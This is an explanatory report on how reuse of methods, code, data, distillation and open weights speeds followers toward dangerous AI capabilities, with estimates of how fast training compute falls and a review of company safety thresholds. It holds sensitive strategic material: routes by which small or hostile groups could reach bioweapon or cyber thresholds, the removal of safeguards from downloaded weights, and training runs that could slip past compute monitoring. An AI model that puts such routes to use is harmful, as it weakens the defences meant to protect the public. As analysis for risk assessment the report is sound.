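# How Reusing Others' Methods and Results Shortens the Time to Dangerous AI Capability

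## What a project can reuse, and what counts as dangerous

Reuse in AI development means building on methods, code, data, model outputs or trained models that others produced. Nearly every developer does it. A research group that reads a rival's paper skips many of the failed attempts behind it, and a company that downloads a finished model skips most of the work of making one. Reuse becomes a safety question when it leads to a dangerous capability. This is an ability of an AI system that could enable mass harm, such as expert help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the automation of AI research. The time a project saves by copying then shortens the time everyone else has to prepare defences.

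The frontier is the most capable AI in existence at a given time. A follower is a project trying to reach a level the frontier has already reached. Followers include rival companies, government laboratories and university groups, and could include a small team that intends harm.

### How developers make a model

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine its output. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up about 350 gigabytes, so the full result of an expensive training run fits on a consumer hard drive, though running the model takes several specialised chips at once.

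The work starts with a method, which consists of an architecture (the pattern of calculations that connects the weights) and a recipe for adjusting the weights. Almost all current language models use a variant of the Transformer, an architecture Google researchers published in 2017. Engineers write code that carries out the recipe across thousands of chips and recovers when some of them fail. Other staff collect data, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much of each kind of data to include. In the main training run, or pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and the software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make later ones slightly better.

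The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples, human judgements of its answers, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and can work through long tasks. Developers test the model throughout, with benchmarks (fixed sets of scored problems) and with evaluations that probe for dangerous abilities.

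Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. More compute generally makes a model more capable, but developers can waste it. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. The research group Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because better data may account for more of the gain than better algorithms do.

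Researchers combine the two quantities in one figure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If a capability took 4 × 10²⁴ operations with the methods of the reference date and takes 10²⁴ with today's, the efficiency gain is 4. A developer who uses 10²⁴ operations today therefore has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴. This simple formula uses the same gain for training runs of every size, which is wrong for scale-dependent innovations. The gain from these methods grows with the amount of compute used, so a small project benefits less from them than a large one.

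The catch-up rate is the factor by which the minimum compute a follower needs to reach an already achieved capability falls each year. At a rate of 10×, a result that required 10²⁵ operations last year requires 10²⁴ this year. Published estimates of the real rate differ widely.

### Where developers draw the line

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name the levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two levels in each field. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels" for the same purpose,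 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a table of thresholds. Anthropic still listed the July 2026 version of its policy as current on December 2.

In biology and chemistry, the lower thresholds concern people without special skill. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives meaningful help in making a known threat to a novice, defined as someone with a basic technical background. Anthropic's lower threshold covers help to people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree in making weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google's level covers "uplift", or added ability, for actors with low to medium resources. OpenAI and Anthropic also set a higher threshold for new weapons. Anthropic's applies once a model could replace the leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise depend on, who Anthropic says number in the hundreds worldwide.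 OpenAI's applies once a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the production of a threat without human intervention.

Each company measures the added help from a model against a different baseline. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, with the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, an ability still counts as dangerous after it has spread, and a follower's model can cross a threshold even if it adds nothing to what is already on the market.

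In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The higher Critical level covers models that can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or that can devise and execute new kinds of attack from a general goal alone. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. It had rated earlier models High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 3, 2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model does meet the Critical threshold. The definition may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI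 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

The thresholds for automated AI research concern speed. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost.

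Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. The policy gives an example of doubling in terms of effective compute. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, two normal years of progress happen in one, so effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

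Whether anyone has crossed this last threshold depends on how one reads it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The independent evaluator METR, which had access to non-public data on Anthropic's models of mid-July, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A date for "automated AI research" can therefore move by months depending on whether it refers to a released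 model, a model in the laboratory or a forecast.

Automated research also affects every other danger. Google recommends its strictest security for models that can fully automate AI research, reasoning that someone with unrestricted access to one and enough computing power could soon reach capabilities far beyond the other thresholds. Reusing such a model would shorten many kinds of later projects.

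Companies use their thresholds to make decisions about particular models, but these thresholds are awkward for tracking hundreds of models over years. For that, researchers use a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmark results, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Combining benchmarks helps because, as Epoch AI notes, models max out individual ones too quickly to show a long trend. The capability lag is the time between the frontier reaching a score and a follower reaching the same score. This lag is an indirect guide to danger because developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and two models with equal general scores may differ a good deal in biology or hacking.

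### What a project can take from others

The least a project can reuse is the knowledge that something is possible. That knowledge includes no instructions, but it helps the project's leaders decide which line of work to fund and gives researchers a reason to fix a failed attempt. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that works through a problem at length before answering, gave rivals this kind of knowledge. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, seemed to catch up with o1 within months.

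A published paper may describe, at least in outline, an architecture, a way of filtering data or a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. The reader still has to turn the description into working software. Published code makes this easier because it includes hundreds of small choices that a paper leaves out. A public dataset saves a project the work of collecting and cleaning data, although frontier developers usually keep their best data private.

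A project can also reuse the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one, by training its own model on them. This is called distillation. The follower sends the stronger model questions and trains on its answers or worked solutions. The follower must be able to use the stronger model in volume but doesn't need access to its weights.

Trained weights are the most complete thing a project can reuse. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Whoever has the weights has the model's capabilities immediately, and can add to them with comparatively little further training. They can also remove safeguards, which is one reason Google gives for protecting the weights of models that reach its misuse thresholds. Someone who stole unpublished weights would have the same abilities.

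Replication means rebuilding a known result from whatever its makers have disclosed. It can draw on everything in this list except the original weights. It also needs tacit knowledge, which is not on the list. This is skill that people acquire by practice and that written descriptions do not fully convey. An engineer who has dealt with failures in a large training run knows which warning signs matter, and may never have written them down. Projects get this knowledge by hiring such people or by making the same mistakes.

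Two models can resemble each other without either team having copied the other, because teams that start from the same earlier papers often arrive at the same idea independently. In such cases, withholding one team's result would have delayed the other only slightly.

### Where the time goes

A project's time divides roughly into six stages: choosing a method, engineering, preparing data, obtaining chips, running experiments and carrying out the final training run. The experiments are the many smaller runs that show which settings are worth using at full size. The table below gives a rough judgement, not a measurement, of how much each kind of reuse shortens each stage. The last row assumes the published model is already close to what the project needs.

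| Reused item | Method | Engineering | Data | Chips | Experiments | Final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that it is possible | some | – | – | – | some | – |
| Published ideas | much | some | some | some | much | some |
| Code | some | much | some | – | some | some |
| Datasets | – | – | much | – | some | – |
| A stronger model's outputs | – | – | much | some | some | some |
| Trained weights | much | much | much | much | much | much |

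Nothing in the first column supplies a chip. Reuse shortens the wait for chips only by reducing how many a project needs.

The gain from reuse can be measured as time saved (the project's duration without reuse minus its duration with reuse) or as a speed-up factor (the first duration divided by the second). A hypothetical project without reuse needs 6 months to choose a method, 6 for engineering, 5 for data, 6 to obtain chips, 10 for experiments and 3 for the final run. Done one after another, these stages take 36 months. If published ideas and code cut the method stage to 1 month, engineering to 2 and experiments to 4, the total falls to 21 months. This saves 15 months, and the speed-up factor is 36 ÷ 21, or about 1.7.

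Real stages overlap, which can reduce the time saved by reuse. Suppose the same invented project orders its chips on the first day, they take 20 months to arrive, and it runs its experiments on rented machines in the meantime. Without reuse, the other preparations take 27 months, so the chips arrive before the team is ready, and the project ends after 30 months, including a three-month final run. With reuse, the preparations take only 12 months, but the final run cannot begin until the chips arrive in month 20, so the project ends after 23. Reuse removes 15 months of work but delivers the result only 7 months sooner, a speed-up factor of about 1.3.

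A catch-up rate is not a speed-up factor. If the compute needed falls tenfold, a poorer project may be able to afford to start, and a richer one may order fewer chips, but that does not mean either will finish in a tenth of the time.

### First arrival and catch-up

When the first project reaches a dangerous capability is a separate question from how soon others follow. GPT-6 Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity, but we don't yet know how long followers will take to match it. For biology, Epoch AI describes a scenario with a short delay, in which novices might be able to train a dangerous model themselves soon after frontier models become good enough to help them.

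Reuse affects both dates, because leaders borrow too. AI research is too wide a field for any single laboratory to make every useful discovery first, so a paper from a lagging group can also speed up the leader. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leader would reach some capability in 24 months and a follower in 48. If a shared idea saves each of them 6 months, they reach it in 18 and 42 months, and the gap between them is still 24. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much reuse has moved the first date.

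Followers have more to draw on than the leader. Once someone has built the first model with a given capability, followers can know for certain that the capability is possible, and they may be able to distil from the model or download its weights. The leader can use only ideas, code, data and the output of weaker models, including its own.

The second date also matters to the leaders' own safety rules. When Google judges how much risk a release would add, it considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own, because overall risk depends on what several developers do. A follower that catches up soon and publishes its weights can therefore weaken the case for strict safeguards at the company it copied.

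## How fast the computing needed for a given capability falls

The amount of computing a follower needs to match a given frontier capability shrinks every year as methods and data improve. Central estimates of the rate range from about 3× to about 60× a year. The spread comes partly from thin data and partly from researchers using the term "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities.

### The efficiency gain as a shift of a curve

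Suppose a laboratory trains several models by one recipe and changes only their size and the amount of training. Plot their capability against the logarithm of their training compute, and the points tend to lie near a straight line:

capability = k · log(compute) + b

The slope k determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The height b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. The logarithm is natural.

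A better recipe raises the line. This is the same as shifting it to the left, because any given capability now takes less compute. If b rises by Δb, then the old recipe with F₁ operations and the new recipe with F₂ operations reach the same capability when

k · log(F₁) + b = k · log(F₂) + b + Δb

which rearranges to

efficiency gain = F₁ / F₂ = exp(Δb / k)

Effective compute is therefore F₂ × exp(Δb / k), the amount the old recipe would have needed. The formula assumes that the two lines are parallel, but scale-dependent innovations make the line steeper. Davidson argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that how much this matters depends on how one measures progress.

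A follower cares about the catch-up rate, which anyone can observe directly by waiting until a model trained with less compute matches last year's best score, then comparing the two models' compute and release dates. A leader needs to know instead how much its next and largest run will gain from better methods. Measuring that requires knowing what the old methods would have achieved with an amount of compute nobody ever used with them. The usual substitute is to train a series of small models the old way, fit a curve and extend it to larger amounts of compute.

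Catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers have more to copy than the leader does. But if further progress at the frontier requires vastly more compute, a better method may help the leader most.

### A line through the cheapest models

The direct method needs a training-compute estimate, a capability score and a release date for each model. An analyst picks a score, finds the first model that reached it, and then keeps each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The analyst plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a line, whose slope gives the yearly fall in compute. The analyst then repeats this for other scores and combines the slopes.

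An analysis from December 2025 did this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks.

| Index score | Record holders | Yearly fall in compute | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11× | 8 |
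| 20 | 8 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6× | 0 |

The median is 16× a year, so the compute needed halves about every three months. The analyst also weighted each score by judgement, giving no weight to the last three because their lines each run through only two models. The weighted average of the slopes is 57× a year, or a halving about every two months.

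Much of the gap between 16× and 57× comes from the row for a score of 45. The first model to reach that score was xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth as much, but training did not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without this row, the same weights give about 25×.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also tried the direct method, using an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They sorted models into ten overlapping bands of capability and found that the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They considered the method so unreliable that they put it in an appendix, and one of their examples shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that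 rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

Errors in the compute figures also tend to make the fall look faster. The line follows the models that used the least compute, so an estimate that is far too low sets the trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model in the row. An early version of the December analysis gave about 200× a year because of a few outliers, including two models with incorrect compute figures. The rows for low scores also list GPT-4 as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20. It probably was the first above 20, and perhaps above 10 and 15, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3. The dataset has no compute figure for that model, and other early models lack either a compute figure or an index score. The line for 5 therefore probably starts too high, and those for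 10 and 15 may too, which would make the fall look faster than it was.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba allow a check by hand. A common approximation counts 6 operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. With 10% added for post-training, that makes

1.1 × 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

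Qwen3-30B-A3B followed about seven and a half months later. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and its training took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 11 times less than the older model's. In a reasoning mode like that of OpenAI's o1, it beat the ordinary assistant version of the older model.

An elevenfold fall should take 12 × ln(11) / ln(yearly rate) months, which is 7.1 months at 57× a year, about 10 at 16×, and more than two years at 3×. The pair therefore fits the fast estimates, but it is only one pair, and the analyst picked both models partly because they were unusually efficient for their time. The newer model also wrote far more text to earn its score, about 60 million tokens on the whole index against 8.5 million for the older one. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole saving, though, because the two base models were also very close in capability before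 post-training.

### A formula fitted to many models

The alternative is to write an equation relating compute, capability and time, and fit it to data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this with more than 200 measurements of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, and is the source of the 3× figure that much later work started from. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, a fall of a little under 3× a year. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5× to 1.8× a year.

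That work covered only pre-training. The approach has another weakness when its formula makes the quality of methods depend only on the date, because it then treats every laboratory as equally good on any given day. In an objection that Epoch AI calls potentially devastating, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias results either way, and that growth might be as much as nine times slower than one such estimate.

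Ho and Denain's group avoided this in 2025 by estimating a separate b for each model. They first built a long-running measure of capability by fitting an S-shaped curve to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The calculation uses neither compute nor release dates.

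Next they estimated k. For this they compared models that shared a recipe and differed mainly in compute, and they had enough data for three families, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, subtracting k · log(compute) from a model's capability leaves its b. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain is

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

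The frontier as a whole rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods and data account for a little over half of the rise. At the same k, the remaining 0.25 units correspond to training runs that grew about 4.5-fold a year.

The estimate's main weakness is its sensitivity to k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, with a 95% interval from 1× to 10×. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×, with an interval from 7× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it, so they put the overall uncertainty at 1× to 50×.

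Other choices also change the central estimate. Tracking the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raises it to 9×. Estimating k from all models at once lowers it to between 2.7× and 3.5×, and a single regression of capability on compute and date gives 20×. Compute and methods improved together during these years, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression.

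### Comparing the estimates

Based on these calculations, the December 2025 analyst estimated that the compute needed falls by 20× a year overall for recent and near-future catch-up, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×. Epoch AI's later best guess, which tries to count post-training compute as well, is 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
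| Fitted formula, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8× to 5× |
| Fitted formula, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | about 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Direct lines, Epoch index | Ten capability bands | about 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Direct lines, Artificial Analysis index | Twelve scores | 16× or 57× | 2× to 30,000× |
| Analyst's judgement, December 2025 | Own lines and earlier studies | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's judgement | All of the above kinds | 10× | 2× to 50× |

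The 3× in the first row is compatible with the later figures because it covers earlier years and leaves out post-training, which has since become a large source of progress. The last two judgements overlap so much that 10× and 20× hardly count as a disagreement. The estimates are too rough to support a second significant digit, but the safest reading for a follower is that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, and quite possibly more than tenfold.

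As a further check, Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that OpenAI released five years later. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From the relation between compute and MMLU scores, Epoch estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by 2× to 5× a year.

High rates are hard to reconcile with how little the models seem to have changed. A rate of 10× a year would mean a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet both are recognisably Transformers. Better data explains part of this. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data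 made training 12.0 times more efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44× over six years.

That is only 1.9× a year, far below the other figures. But these experiments left out post-training and used tiny models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a strong open-weight model from September 2025, used nearly 400,000 times as much compute. Patel and Han think that careful filtering of data may matter less in large models, which have room to absorb poor text. They also argue that new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a measure of efficiency at a fixed size doesn't capture. This split helps a copying project, which can get the larger of the two gains by downloading a public dataset.

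### Objections to the fast estimates

Critics of the December 2025 analysis first questioned its outliers. One argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B drove the result, since both developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the analyst recalculated without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Some of the estimates still depend heavily on a single model. The estimate for a score of 10 ranges from 1.15× to about 10 million× a year, depending on which record holder is left out.

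The critic's other suggestion, to calculate one number for Grok and Llama and another for GPT, Claude and Gemini, passes this test. Catching up with a wasteful model is easier than catching up with an efficient one, so separate numbers would be more useful to a follower than an average of both. However, nobody can calculate the number for GPT, Claude and Gemini well, because their developers rarely disclose training compute.

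Tuning to benchmarks could also make catch-up look faster than it is. Developers of newer models know the popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a small model may match an older one's score without being as useful. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which a major laboratory had reported results and once from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first set, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly that large, so the test found no clear sign of tuning. With so few benchmarks, however, it could have missed a moderate amount.

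Epoch AI found that progress in capabilities sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on several measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on that kind of setting. Efficiency may therefore also improve fastest on whatever developers train for, and a rate measured on mathematics and coding may be wrong for biology.

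The compute figures mostly leave out post-training. For the great majority of models in the 2023–2025 data, the analyst thought post-training added less than a tenth to total compute, which would hardly change an elevenfold reduction. Grok 4 was an exception. If post-training doubled the newer model's total and added little to the older model's, the reduction would be only about 5.5-fold. Epoch AI considers the omission serious because developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to establish a trend.

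Reasoning models get part of their score from extra computing each time someone uses them, so the critic thought training compute was no longer a fair measure of what a capability costs. In the Qwen comparison, the newer model was 11 times cheaper to train but 11 times more expensive to run on the whole index (about $38, against $3.40 for the older model). The analyst answered that these sums are small beside a serious attacker's budget, and pointed to an experiment in which a language model produced working software exploits for about $24 each. The critic agreed that the tasks models could do in 2025 cost very little, but thought it better to look at the most demanding tasks for which models were then economically useful, where the absolute costs do matter.

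Both have a point, and which one matters depends on how the model is used. The newer Qwen model uses about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so completing the index takes some 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly a two-millionth of what its training took. A group that wants a few answers can ignore this computation, but it matters to a group that wants thousands of copies doing research around the clock.

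*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by 5× to 10× a year, and estimated that better algorithms accounted for about 3×. Although these prices are for using a model rather than training one, the December analyst treated them as a small reason to lean towards lower rates.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because counting only the final training run misses compute that someone else used. Including them changed the result little, lowering the central value from about 6× to 5×. Excluding them is also hard to do consistently, since developers often don't disclose whether they distilled. The case for counting them is strong when estimating how fast followers catch up, because a follower benefits from the stronger model no matter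 who paid for it. The resulting rate applies only to followers who can query such a model in volume, and it doesn't show how fast the leader can move without one.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The December 2025 analyst used the 20× rate to predict that by September 29, 2026, the least training compute used to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The central figure is roughly the compute needed to train a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token on 10.5 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about as many parameters per token, took four times as much compute to train and scored far below 65.

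The critic instead forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. That implies a fall of 12.7×, so the two disagreed much less than it had seemed from their argument. The critic also expected this target to overstate real catch-up, for the reasons about benchmarks and reasoning given above, so even an exactly correct forecast would not have settled the whole dispute.

The date has passed without a clear answer, because Artificial Analysis replaced the index with version 4.0 in January 2026. The new version uses a harder mix of tests, and the best models' scores dropped from above 70 to about 50. A score of 65 on the old scale has no exact equivalent on the new one. To settle the question, someone would have to run the ten old benchmarks on the small models of 2026 and find reliable compute figures for each model.

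### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

The benchmark-based estimates above all use data that ends in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pre-training loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), and OpenAI links losses below 0.8 to transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

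METR then fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the series. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI makes as much progress in less than two months as it previously made in a year.

A plot of loss against release date does not show that efficiency is now improving seven times as fast, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an explanation that fits the timing. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a short series of larger runs. If so, the line is steep because of that backlog, and it should flatten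 once the backlog is used up.

Others question the measurement itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact, but thinks this unlikely. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no matching break in trend. Techkoll (2026), in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, reports that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output tokens.

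In the older part of the curve, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the models became far more capable. Measuring loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress, so estimates that cover only pre-training, such as the 2024 figure of 3×, are probably too low for recent years.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point with the company's own data. It gives Anthropic's loss curve and explains what the curve omits, above all reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards a model for good results. In the figures, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5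 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower. Each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took considerably less, he added, and outside estimates have typically been too high. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure on social media and confirmed that it includes post-training.

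In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called this very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous training runs might fit on clusters too small to be monitored. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

Kaplan's correction also affects the direct method. Developers of open-weight models often publish parameter and token counts, so outsiders can calculate those models' compute fairly well, but estimates for closed models involve much more guesswork. If outsiders also overestimated the compute of earlier closed models, any line that begins with one of them starts too high and overstates the catch-up rate.

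## Whether small projects gain as much from new methods as large ones

A catch-up rate describes the cheapest model that matches an old result, whoever trains it. A project with a small budget can't use it to predict how much a new method will save at that budget, or how much the same method will help a richer rival.

### How one improvement helps both ends

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less spending, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of spending buys more performance, so groups that could already reach the old level can now go beyond it. Their model counts spending in dollars, because cheaper chips have the same two consequences as better methods:

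performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with three actors: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each actor's spending stays the same from year to year, and all three get each improvement at the same time. At the start, none can train a model with some capability X. After one round of improvements the company can, after a second the firm can, and after a third the individual can. By then the company's models are well past X. Access spreads, but the richest actor still reaches each new capability first, including the dangerous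 ones.

In practice, conditions mostly favour the leader more than they do in this example. Large companies increase their spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Large companies also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Some companies also design their own chips and pay less for them than outsiders do.

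A performance ceiling helps followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. If a dangerous task has such a ceiling, the leader eventually loses its advantage. In the meantime, the leader could use its head start to build defences, for instance by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, because even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker model.

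Specialised models are an exception to the rule that the biggest spender reaches a new capability first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, at most a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small group could afford a training run of that size without waiting for methods to improve.

### Methods that work better at scale

In the straight-line formula for capability, a better recipe raised the height b and left the slope k alone, which gives every project the same saving. Suppose the new recipe also changes the slope, from k₁ to k₂. Setting the old and new capabilities equal then gives

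F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k₁) × F₂^(k₂/k₁ − 1)

As before, F₁ and F₂ are the compute that the old and new recipes need. If the slopes are equal, the last factor is 1. If the new slope is steeper, as with scale-dependent innovations, the saving grows with the size of the run. Ho and colleagues recognised that some progress might work this way but left the question for later research. Measuring this effect would take evidence on how much capability had risen at several very different levels of compute.

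In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) experimentally compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what came before. They trained small models of both kinds on web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each design, and recorded how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

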